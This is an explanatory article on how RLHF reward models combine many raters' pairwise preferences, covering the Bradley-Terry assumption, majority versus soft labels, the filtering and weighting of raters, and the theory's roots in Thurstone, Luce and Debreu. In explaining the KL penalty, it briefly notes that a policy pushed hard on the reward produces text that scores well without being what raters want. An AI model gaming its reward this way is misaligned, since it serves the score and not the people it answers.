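# Combining the preferences of many human raters in reward models: ordinal data, cardinal scores and the Bradley-Terry assumption

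## How the preferences of many raters become one reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' responses. People compare responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to give any response a numerical score. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT in early 2022 and for ChatGPT later that year.

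RLHF is now one part of post-training, the work that developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it beside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, such as mathematics problems. RLHF covers qualities that a program can't easily check, such as tone, tact and the right amount of detail. People differ on these qualities, but the reward model still returns one number per response, derived from the choices of many raters (also called annotators or labelers).

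### From prompts to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the InstructGPT pipeline, which became the template for later work. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting model could follow instructions tolerably well. It generated most of the responses that the contractors then compared, and it served as the fixed reference point for the last stage of training.

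For each of about 33,000 prompts, most of them from users of OpenAI's API, a contractor then ranked four to nine sampled responses. A ranking of four responses gives 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. To build the reward model, the team copied the instruction-following model and replaced its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then trained this network on the pairs.

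Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compare RLHF with an election. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF, the supply of possible responses is endless, each rater sees a tiny sample of them, and each response reaches few raters. A simple tally of votes is not enough, because developers also need scores for responses that nobody has rated, including ones that no model has written yet. The reward model therefore has to generalise from rated text to new text as well as combine the judgements of different people. Dai and Fleisig observe that research has focused almost entirely on generalisation.

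In the final stage, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In this role the language model is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses.

### The formula, the loss and the objective

To get from pairs to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

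$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of a response. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", so the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.73 when $y_1$ scores one point higher, and about 0.88 when it scores two points higher. Adding ten points to every score leaves the differences and therefore the probabilities unchanged, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' own example answers scored zero on average.

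Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does so by minimising the logistic loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in D} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $D$ is the set of recorded comparisons and $|D|$ their number, $y_w$ is the response that the rater chose, $y_l$ the one that the rater rejected, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the network. A pair adds little to the loss if the chosen response already leads by a wide margin (0.13 for a lead of two points) and a good deal if it trails (2.13 when it is two points behind). Each training step nudges $\theta$ so that chosen responses rise relative to rejected ones.

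The policy then has its own objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score of the policy $\pi$'s responses over prompts $x$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model. (Some authors write $1/\beta$ instead, in which case a large $\beta$ means a weak penalty.) Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates what raters want, and a policy trained hard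 to raise the score will produce text that scores well without being what raters want.

This objective has an exact solution, at least on the assumption that the policy can take any form at all. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of what voting theory has to offer here, give it as follows, in the notation above:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

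The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. If the reference model writes two responses equally often and one scores a point higher, the trained policy writes the higher-scoring one about 2.7 times as often with $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often with $\beta = 0.1$. The size of the gap between scores therefore matters a great deal, and so does any error in it. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular alternative, aims at the same objective by training the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, but it also has to reconcile raters who disagree.

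### Ordinal and cardinal information

Suppose two friends are choosing one dish to share, a curry or a soup. Ana would rather have the curry but would happily eat either. Ben would rather have the soup, because curry makes him ill. Ordinal information is which of two options a person prefers, without how much, and on that basis the friends are tied at one vote each. Cardinal information is how much a person prefers one option to the other, on a scale where differences can be compared and added. With that in hand the soup wins easily. (Setting Ana's mild preference against Ben's strong one also takes a common unit for the two of them, which is a further demand and a hard one to meet.)

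The labels in $D$ are ordinal. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert contrasts asking a rater to score a sentence about Paris from 1 to 5 with asking which of two answers about Paris is better. A score is at least meant to show how good the sentence is, but a choice doesn't show how much better one answer is than the other. Lambert reports that even when raters can answer "much better" or "slightly better", almost everyone reduces the reply to chosen and rejected before training.

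The reward model's scores are cardinal in form. The policy objective averages them, and the exponential in its solution turns every difference between them into a ratio of probabilities. Raters don't report how far apart two responses are, so the Bradley-Terry model infers the distance from how often one response beats the other, assuming that all raters share one reward and err in the same way.

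### Two readings of disagreement

Under that assumption, raters share one judgement of which response is better, and they disagree only because some make random errors. A rater might be tired, misread the prompt, or find the two responses so close that she picks one arbitrarily. Collecting more labels corrects for this kind of disagreement because the errors cancel out.

The other view is that raters want different things. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. Neither user has made a mistake, and each would make the same choice again, so collecting more labels would only give a more precise estimate of how raters are split.

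Both kinds of disagreement surely occur, but their proportions are hard to establish. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. They also split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the held-out group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. This suggests that a reward model carries over to new raters of the same sort, but it is weak evidence that the raters share one judgement, since a new group with the same mixture of tastes would give much the same result. The paper claims alignment only to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people".

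Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the causes of disagreement more directly. They obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets and found that raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They then sorted samples of these divided pairs by apparent cause, with some pairs having several. Response length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while factual errors and other defects in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. On this evidence, taste and vague prompts explain more of the disagreement than carelessness. However, the researchers inferred the causes by reading the examples, and they agreed only moderately well (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement).

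Counts of who disagreed with whom may not show whether raters hold different values or just make mistakes. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint, reanalyses MultiPref, in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged every pair. On pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Leaving ties aside, the rate would be roughly the same if every pair had a right answer and each rater independently missed it about 18% of the time.

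Some labels may fit neither reading. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels reflect no preference, because the rater answered only because the form required it. Other labels come from raters who interpret the question differently, so that "helpful" means informative to one and emotionally supportive to another. They accept that the random-error view is a fair approximation when raters understand the criterion alike, hold stable opinions and can express them on the form. Many comparisons between a plainly good and a plainly bad response meet these conditions, but questions of harm or political neutrality often do not.

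The logistic loss does not distinguish random error among raters who agree from disagreement between raters. Five raters might all judge a short answer slightly better than a long one, but pick the long one two times in five because the pair is close. In another group of five, three might firmly prefer the short answer and two the long one. If each group returns three labels for the short answer and two for the long, the datasets are identical, because a training example contains only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, with no record of who chose. The loss and the scores are therefore also the same. For the same reason, a gap of zero between two scores may mean that everyone finds the responses equally good, or that half the raters strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

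### Five raters and three responses

Suppose someone asks a model how to sleep better. Response A is brief and direct, B is long and thorough, and C is a clumsier version of B. Five raters rank the three responses. Three like brevity and rank A over B over C. The other two want detail and rank B over C over A. None of the raters has made a mistake, and each would give the same ranking again.

The win share of one response over another is the fraction of raters who prefer it:

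| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Win share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| A over C | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| B over C | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |

If majorities should decide, A should score highest, because a majority prefers it in both of its comparisons. But two of the five raters put A last, while nobody puts B last, since all five prefer it to C. Strength of feeling might also matter, and the rankings don't show it. The three who chose A could like B nearly as much while the other two find A useless, or the three could hate long answers while the two barely care, and the rankings would be the same.

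A reward model trained on these fifteen choices will still rank one of the three responses highest and set definite distances between their scores. If the raters shared one standard and differed only by accident, the scores would estimate how good each response is by that standard. These five raters have no shared standard, so the scores need another interpretation. Halpern and colleagues write that reward modelling then "becomes a form of preference aggregation", which makes it a kind of vote, under a rule the developers may never have chosen.

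## From raters' rankings to training pairs: what is done with disagreement before training

Before fitting any model, developers decide how many people judge each pair, how to handle split verdicts, whose labels count and which pairs to send out for labelling. These decisions partly determine how the raters' preferences are combined. A 3-to-2 split may reach the reward model as a split or as a plain win, or the pair may never reach it.

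### One rater per pair, or several

With a fixed labelling budget, collecting a second label for one pair means leaving another pair unlabelled. *Clean or Annotate* (2021), which concerns labelling in general rather than preferences, compares 12,000 examples labelled once with 4,000 examples labelled three times and decided by majority vote. The extra labels help most where people largely agree. If 90% of possible raters prefer response A to response B, a single rater picks B 10% of the time, and a majority of three picks it only 2.8% of the time. If 60% prefer A, a single rater picks B 40% of the time, a majority of three 35%, and a majority of five 32%.

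A dataset with one label per pair can still reflect disagreement. Suppose brief answers meet long ones in 1,000 pairs, each judged by a different rater, and people divide as in the sleep example. About 600 labels will favour the brief answer and 400 the long one, and a reward model can learn that split from the pattern across pairs. But nobody can tell from a single pair whether raters would disagree about it. Zhang and colleagues point out that public preference datasets used to have either one rater per example or labels that their makers had already merged, so they couldn't be used to study disagreement. Their own study was possible only because the makers of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 helped them release the individual labels.

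### Splitting rankings into pairs

The InstructGPT team asked for rankings to speed up the work. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, all of which reflect the same contractor's taste. If she likes brevity, the shortest of nine responses may win all eight of its comparisons because of that one preference. Rankings also hide inconsistency. Someone who judges pairs separately may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which would suggest close calls or confusion, but a ranking can't record such a cycle.

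Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Because the pairs were not independent, with each response appearing in up to eight of them, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They then put all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step and divided the loss by the number of pairs. The network had to process each response only once, and its accuracy on held-out data improved markedly. Dividing the loss also gives each rater's ranking the same weight, whatever its length. Without the division, a ranking of nine responses (36 pairs) would weigh six times as much as a ranking of four (6 pairs).

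Splitting a ranking into pairs discards the positions. Comparing the first-ranked response with the ninth produces the same label as comparing it with the second, and the model can learn only from the remaining pairs that the ninth response lost to all the others.

### How often raters disagree

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of contractors from the same vendors but did not give them the screening test that the first group had passed. The second group's members agreed with each other on 77.3% of comparisons, compared with 72.6% in the first group, so the screening test evidently hadn't produced an unusually uniform group.

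An average agreement rate gives little information about individual pairs. Ignoring ties, a rate of 72.6% could arise if 84% of contractors favoured the same response on every pair, or if they were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. A single reward score would suit most contractors on every pair in the first case, but in the second case the evenly split pairs would have no majority preference for it to reflect.

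Telling such cases apart requires individual labels, which Zhang and colleagues had for about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 12,000 in HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair and either judged one response significantly or slightly better or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the researchers took the difference between a rater's two scores as that rater's preference. They counted a pair as diverging when raters chose different winners, unless all of them had reported only ties or slight preferences. The rates of 39% and 24% given earlier therefore leave out mild splits. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

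Length was the most common cause of disagreement among raters. Formatting contributed to the disagreement in 20% of the MultiPref sample and 32% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and ambiguous prompts did in 20% and 22%, respectively. In another 20% of the MultiPref sample, raters were comparing two refusals, so some of the disagreement was over how a model should decline a request.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

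When several raters have judged a pair, the simplest option is to record the majority's choice and discard the count. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent deployments do this on purpose and treat the lost detail as noise. In the sleep example, the fifteen choices become three labels: the brief answer A over the thorough answer B, A over the clumsier C, and B over C. A has two wins, B has one and C has none, so A ranks first.

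The Copeland rule, a standard method in voting theory, ranks options by how many majority contests they win. A reward model trained on majority labels follows this rule because each contest adds one win to one side, however close the vote was. If every pair of responses to a prompt counts equally and the scores can take any values, the response with more wins gets the higher score. Training on all fifteen choices applies a different rule, which puts B first. The Copeland rule always favours a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, because it wins every contest. Here the Condorcet winner is A. Majorities can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, in which case each response has one win and all three tie.

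Majority labels don't record the margin of victory. If all five raters had ranked A over B over C, the three labels would be the same, so the reward model gets no information about the two raters who put A last. A narrow majority is also easy to reverse. If one of the three raters who like brevity came to prefer B to A, the label for that pair would flip and B would take first place, whereas two raters could change their minds about B and C without changing any label.

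This account assumes that each prompt has several responses, all compared with each other. MultiPref and HelpSteer3, a later dataset from NVIDIA, have only two responses per prompt, and so one comparison. The network therefore has to connect comparisons across prompts through similarities in the text, and the Copeland rule describes the result that the labels push the network towards, rather than a count that anyone carries out.

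Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whether it is wrong to ignore the margin of a majority vote depends on the raters' role. If they are extending the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, disagreement is mostly error, and a majority label is a sensible way to remove it. If they are supplying evidence, a majority is a reasonable guide to a factual question, but when the question is what a community finds offensive, the share of people on each side is what needs to be measured. Raters might also hold a kind of authority as representatives of the public. Coyne takes majority rule as the starting point there, because people often accept it even when they lose, particularly if they vote on many issues and win some of them. That defence is weak for lasting tastes, because if two raters want detail and three want brevity, the two will lose on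 every prompt where length is at stake.

### Keeping the split

Developers can keep the count instead, by training on every label separately or by using a soft label, a target equal to the win share. If $p$ is the share of raters who prefer A to B, and $d = r(A) - r(B)$ is the gap between their scores, the loss for the pair becomes

$$\ell(d) = -\,p \log \sigma(d) \;-\; (1-p)\log \sigma(-d).$$

With $p = 0.6$ this is the average of the ordinary loss over three labels for A and two for B. The two methods therefore have the same optimal scores if every pair has the same number of raters. If the number varies, separate labels give a pair with five raters more weight than a pair with three, while soft labels weight them equally.

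*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compares soft labels with drawing one recorded vote at random for each example at the start of every pass through the data. It shows that the two methods have the same expected objective but can still behave differently in training. On CIFAR-10H, a set of pictures that many people have classified, they performed equally well when the full spread of votes was available, but drawing single votes worked better when each picture had only a few. The result may carry over to preference data, which also has few votes when three to five raters judge each pair, although most pictures have a right answer and many comparisons of responses don't.

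Combining raters' judgments requires first deciding what counts as a vote. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) pools MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers, treats "clearly better" and "slightly better" alike, and counts a tie as half a vote for each side. If two raters choose A, one chooses B and one calls a tie, A's soft label is 2.5 out of 4, or 0.625, while the majority label is A.

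*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a paper on collective control of AI, reports that soft labels preserve valid disagreement and have improved predictions in several settings. In *ResponseRank* (2025), Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues use agreement between raters as a stand-in for strength of preference, though they warn that such signals are noisy and confounded by other influences.

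Zhang and colleagues tested whether keeping every label makes reward models more cautious on contested pairs. They trained Bradley-Terry models, built on the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, once on majority labels and once on all labels, and tried them on about 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. For each pair they recorded the probability that the model assigned to its own favourite, which is 0.5 if it is indifferent and close to 1 if it is sure. The averages were:

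| Dataset and training labels | Pairs where no rater opposed the majority | Contested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority labels | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| MultiPref, all labels | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| HelpSteer2, majority labels | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| HelpSteer2, all labels | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Training on all labels lowered the models' confidence in general but hardly improved their ability to separate contested pairs from agreed ones. In a further test, the researchers treated a small score gap as a sign that a pair was contested. The models trained on all labels scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. They predicted raters' choices about as accurately as models trained on majority labels.

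So the split can remain in the training data and still not show in the scores for new pairs. This may partly reflect the experiment's small scale (one 8-billion-parameter model and roughly ten thousand pairs per dataset), but it is also what one would expect from a loss that doesn't distinguish a close call from a divided group.

Replacing the raters with a language model doesn't help either. When Zhang and colleagues had a model judge pairs from MultiPref, it chose a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that raters disagreed on and 73.1% of those they agreed on.

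### Dropping contested pairs

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes its handling of disagreement in unusual detail. Three to five people rated each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no zero. The team removed a pair if any rater found neither response valid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three ratings closest to each other, dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points, and rounded the average to a whole number. Pairs whose average rounded to zero stayed in the published data, but the team left them out when training reward models.

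Suppose five raters give −2, −2, 1, 1 and 2. The three closest ratings are 1, 1 and 2, and their average rounds to 1, so the pair is used in training as a slight preference for response 2. The ratings from the two people who clearly preferred response 1 are dropped. If there are only three raters, and they give −2, 1 and 1, the pair is excluded because the ratings span three points.

Under these rules, the three remaining raters chose the same winner in every pair used to train the reward model. Ratings on both sides of zero can lie within two points of each other only if each is −1 or 1, and the average of three such ratings rounds to zero, so the pair is excluded. The win share in the training data is therefore always 3 to 0, even if some of the original raters chose the other response.

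Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for the published dataset, which they attribute to filtering, strict recruitment and quality control. HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier dataset filtered in much the same way, has a kappa of 0.878, compared with 0.389 for HelpSteer2's unfiltered helpfulness scores. Filtering may not explain the whole gap, because the raters answered different questions, but keeping only the ratings that agree most will itself raise the measured agreement.

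The team dropped pairs with large disagreements, reasoning that the task was probably too subjective or that raters had overlooked something. Reward models trained on the filtered data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten points higher than earlier models. These benchmarks treat one response in each pair as correct, so a model can score well by learning clear cases, and the scores don't measure how it handles questions of taste.

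No comparable public account seems to exist for the current models of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Wang and colleagues note that all three still hire human specialists to annotate data, but that doesn't reveal what the companies do when raters disagree about a pair. They could train on the majority label, train on the share of raters who preferred each response, or drop the pair. Even when developers describe their choices, Coyne finds that technical reports often justify them only partly or not at all.

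### Screening and weighting raters

Developers also reduce disagreement by choosing and instructing the people who rate. Ouyang and colleagues selected contractors for their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and their ability to spot harmful text, then trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries or regions took part in HelpSteer3, where raters needed a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering experience for code. Raters also received guidelines on what to value, such as enough comments in code, so two raters who both prefer the better-commented program may be following the guidelines.

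The firm that manages the raters may also affect how strong their judgements are. In HelpSteer3, raters managed by Scale AI mostly gave strong preferences, with scores peaking near −2 and 2, while the scores from raters managed by another firm, Translated, clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, though the second group also worked on different prompts, which may have been easier.

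Developers often check the quality of raters' work by comparing their answers with the designers' own or with other raters' answers. Coyne considers both checks reasonable if raters are standing in for the designers. If raters are meant to represent a varied public, low agreement does not indicate bad work, and removing people who disagree makes the sample less representative.

The same difficulty affects methods that keep every rater but trust some more than others. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) object that standard training treats a 3-to-2 vote exactly like a 5-to-0 vote. Their method assumes that each pair has a true but unobserved preference. It starts with a guess at the true preferences, estimates how often each rater gives each answer when a given preference is true, uses those estimates to improve the guess,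 and repeats until the results settle. It gives each rater a reliability score between 0 and 1.

The method then weights each pair by how far reliable raters agree. It measures agreement as $1 - H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the weighted vote, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. With equally reliable raters, a 5-to-0 vote gets 1, a 4-to-1 vote 0.28 and a 3-to-2 vote 0.03. Another formula turns this score into a multiplier on the loss that never falls below one half. A contested pair counts for less, but it still enters training as a win for one side.

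In the sleep example, the method would penalise raters for having a minority taste. In a simplified version, a rater's reliability is the share of her labels that match the majority. The three who like brevity match it every time and score 1, while the two who like detail match it only on B over C and score one third. With these weights, the vote for A over B rises from 60% to 82%, which makes a difference in taste look like near-consensus. The full method could go further, because it would count the votes of a rater who almost always opposed the majority as evidence for the other side. Huang and colleagues say that their "true preference" is a statistical device and not meant to impose one correct answer. They also report better results than standard methods on alignment benchmarks. But the method can reduce the weight of both careless raters and raters with unusual tastes, and it cannot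 distinguish between them using disagreement alone.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose weights that avoid this problem, in principle. They would check whether each rater agrees with her own answers when a question is repeated later, reworded or shown with the responses in a different order. A rater who always prefers more detail would keep her full weight, while one who clicks at random would lose some. The repeated questions use up labels that could have gone to new pairs.

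### Which pairs go out for labelling

Before anyone rates a response, developers influence how much raters will disagree by choosing which pairs to compare. Two answers from the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so even raters who share a standard will disagree by chance. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, and the paper's analysis shows that raters then put more pairs in the right order, if quality follows a bell curve or a similar distribution. This assumes that a right order exists, but raters who differ about length will still disagree when they compare a good short answer to one question with a good long answer to another.

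Other methods choose each new pair based on earlier results. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared several of them in a simulation. They gave each of 100 items a true value, drawn from a bell curve, and simulated comparisons with a formula in which the better item usually wins and items of similar value often tie. They then measured the correlation between each method's estimates and the true values. Comparing every pair took 4,950 comparisons and gave a correlation of about 0.96.

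The most efficient method was a variant of the Swiss tournament, the chess format in which players meet opponents with similar scores. It picks the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict by maximising $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the estimated chance that the first item wins. This product is largest at $p = 0.5$. The method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. Above about 15,000 comparisons, pairing every item with every other and counting wins gave the best results. A practical drawback of the tournament is that raters must work in rounds and wait for new pairs.

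No human raters took part, and every item had one true value, so an outcome was unpredictable only when two items were close in value. With real raters, an outcome can also be unpredictable because people want different things. A method that looks for pairs with $p$ near 0.5 would then keep requesting labels for comparisons on which tastes differ, such as brief answers against long ones, and more labels would not make the raters agree. If the developers then filtered the results as in HelpSteer3, they would discard many of the labels they had paid for.

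## How Bradley-Terry turns wins and losses into distances

The Bradley-Terry model infers distances from how often one response beats another, so it depends on inconsistency in the raters' choices. If one response beats another 95 times in 100, the model puts them far apart, and if it wins only 55 times, the model puts them close together. If raters always agreed with themselves and with each other, their choices would show the order of the responses but not the distances between them.

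### From noisy judgements to log-odds

Suppose that each response to a prompt has a fixed value, which a rater perceives with some random error. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the values of two responses, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ the errors. She picks the first response if $v_1+\varepsilon_1$ is larger than $v_2+\varepsilon_2$, which happens when the true gap, $d = v_1 - v_2$, is larger than $\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1$.

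The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the errors are independent draws from one Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. In its standard form, an error falls below $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-t})$. If the error on the first response happens to be $t$, that response wins whenever the error on the second is below $d+t$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-(d+t)})$. Averaging over all possible values of $t$, with the substitution $u=e^{-t}$, gives

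$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \int_0^\infty e^{-u}\,e^{-u e^{-d}}\,du = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} = \sigma(d).$$

Running the formula backwards turns a win share $p$ into a distance:

$$d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of winning, so the distance $d$ between two responses is the log-odds that one beats the other. A win share of 0.6 gives a distance of 0.41, a share of 0.9 gives 2.20, and a share of 0.99 gives 4.60. The training loss for a pair with win share $p$ is lowest where $\sigma(d)=p$, so training moves the distances toward these same values.

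Because distances have to add up, the model does more than restate win shares; it also makes predictions that the data can contradict. If A beats B three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1. If B also beats C three times in four, adding the two distances means multiplying the odds, so the model predicts that A beats C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time.

The errors can come from differences between raters, even if each rater is perfectly consistent. Sun, Shen and Ton derive the formula for this case in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each rater has a fixed personal bias for or against each response, and the randomness comes from which rater judges the pair. In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2023) likewise allow the same number to represent either the share of a population that prefers an option or the probability that one person picks it. Bradley-Terry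 can therefore hold exactly in a group whose members firmly disagree, but only if a rater's bias towards one response is unrelated to her bias towards the others. A rater who likes brevity doesn't meet that condition, because she favours every short answer.

### The zero and the unit of the scale

If the errors have noise scale $s$ instead of 1, the probability becomes $\sigma\big((v_1-v_2)/s\big)$. A gap of 2 with $s=2$ gives the same choice probabilities as a gap of 1 with $s=1$, so no number of comparisons can separate value from noise. Training fixes the unit by setting $s=1$, which makes one point of score equal to one unit of rater noise.

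The zero of the scale is also arbitrary, and when raters only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own zero. This does no harm in the final stage of training, because the policy chooses among responses to a given prompt.

The choice of unit affects the policy. With fitted scores $v/s$, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{v/(s\beta)}$. Raters who are twice as noisy therefore have the same effect as doubling the penalty coefficient $\beta$. Developers usually tune $\beta$ by trial, which can compensate for the average noise but not for noise that varies between kinds of prompts.

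### Thurstone, Luce and Debreu

The idea goes back to 1927, when Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* showed how to build scales for qualities with no physical measure, such as the excellence of handwriting. An observer who compares two specimens many times does not always give the same answer, and the proportion of comparisons each specimen wins determines the distance between them. Thurstone modelled the fluctuations in judgement with a normal curve. He treated the zero of the scale as arbitrary and used the size of the fluctuations for one specimen as the unit.

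Bradley and Terry's 1952 formula has the same structure with a different curve. It gives each option a positive weight, and an option's chance of winning is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights. The score is the logarithm of the weight. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce described a rule for choosing among any number of options, each with a probability proportional to its weight. Sun, Shen and Ton recount that Christiano and colleagues, whose 2017 paper shaped modern RLHF, justified their formula as a special case of Luce's rule.

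Most economists of the time held that choices reveal only an order of preference. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) describes choice frequencies as one of several ways to infer more than an order. Gérard Debreu used them this way in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), and *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) summarises his conditions for doing so. The central one is that if a person picks $a$ over $b$ at least as often as $c$ over $d$, she must also pick $a$ over $c$ at least as often as $b$ over $d$. Distances along a line behave this way, since $a-b \ge c-d$ implies $a-c \ge b-d$. The other conditions require a set of options without gaps and choice probabilities that vary smoothly.

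Under these conditions, there is a utility function that assigns two options a larger difference in utility the more often one beats the other. Only the function's zero and unit are arbitrary, so it is cardinal. The result doesn't require a logistic curve, so choice frequencies can yield distances without the Bradley-Terry formula.

Treating those distances as strengths of preference is a further step. The philosopher Patrick Suppes did so for utilities derived from gambles, but Baccelli and Mongin find his view unclear for utilities derived from choice frequencies.

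### Whole rankings

Luce's rule also gives a formula for rankings of more than two responses, known as the Plackett-Luce model. The rater picks the best response from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the probability of ranking $k$ responses in the order $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_k$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_k \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

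With two responses, Plackett-Luce is the Bradley-Terry model. With more, it differs from the InstructGPT method of splitting a ranking into pairs. If three responses have equal scores, Plackett-Luce gives each of the six possible rankings a probability of 1/6. Treating the three pairs as independent contests gives each ranking 1/8, and the remaining quarter goes to cycles, which can't occur in a ranking. Plackett-Luce treats a ranking of nine responses as eight successive choices instead of 36 separate contests, but it still infers the distances from noise and needs the same assumptions about raters.

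### One reward, one noise scale, one curve

Bradley-Terry infers distances from wins and losses by assuming that raters share one reward function, that their choices are equally noisy, and that the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards.

It takes at least three responses to show that raters lack a shared reward, because any win share between two responses fits some reward gap. Davidson and Marschak use a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win share against C must be at least as large as the larger of the other two shares. In the sleep example, the brief answer A beats the thorough answer B with a share of 0.6, and B beats its clumsier version C every time. With a shared reward, A should also beat C every time, but its share is only 0.6. That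 would still be too low if a few careless clicks reduced B's share against C to 0.95. The mismatch arises because the raters' tastes in length affect how B and C do against A, but cancel out when B is compared with C.

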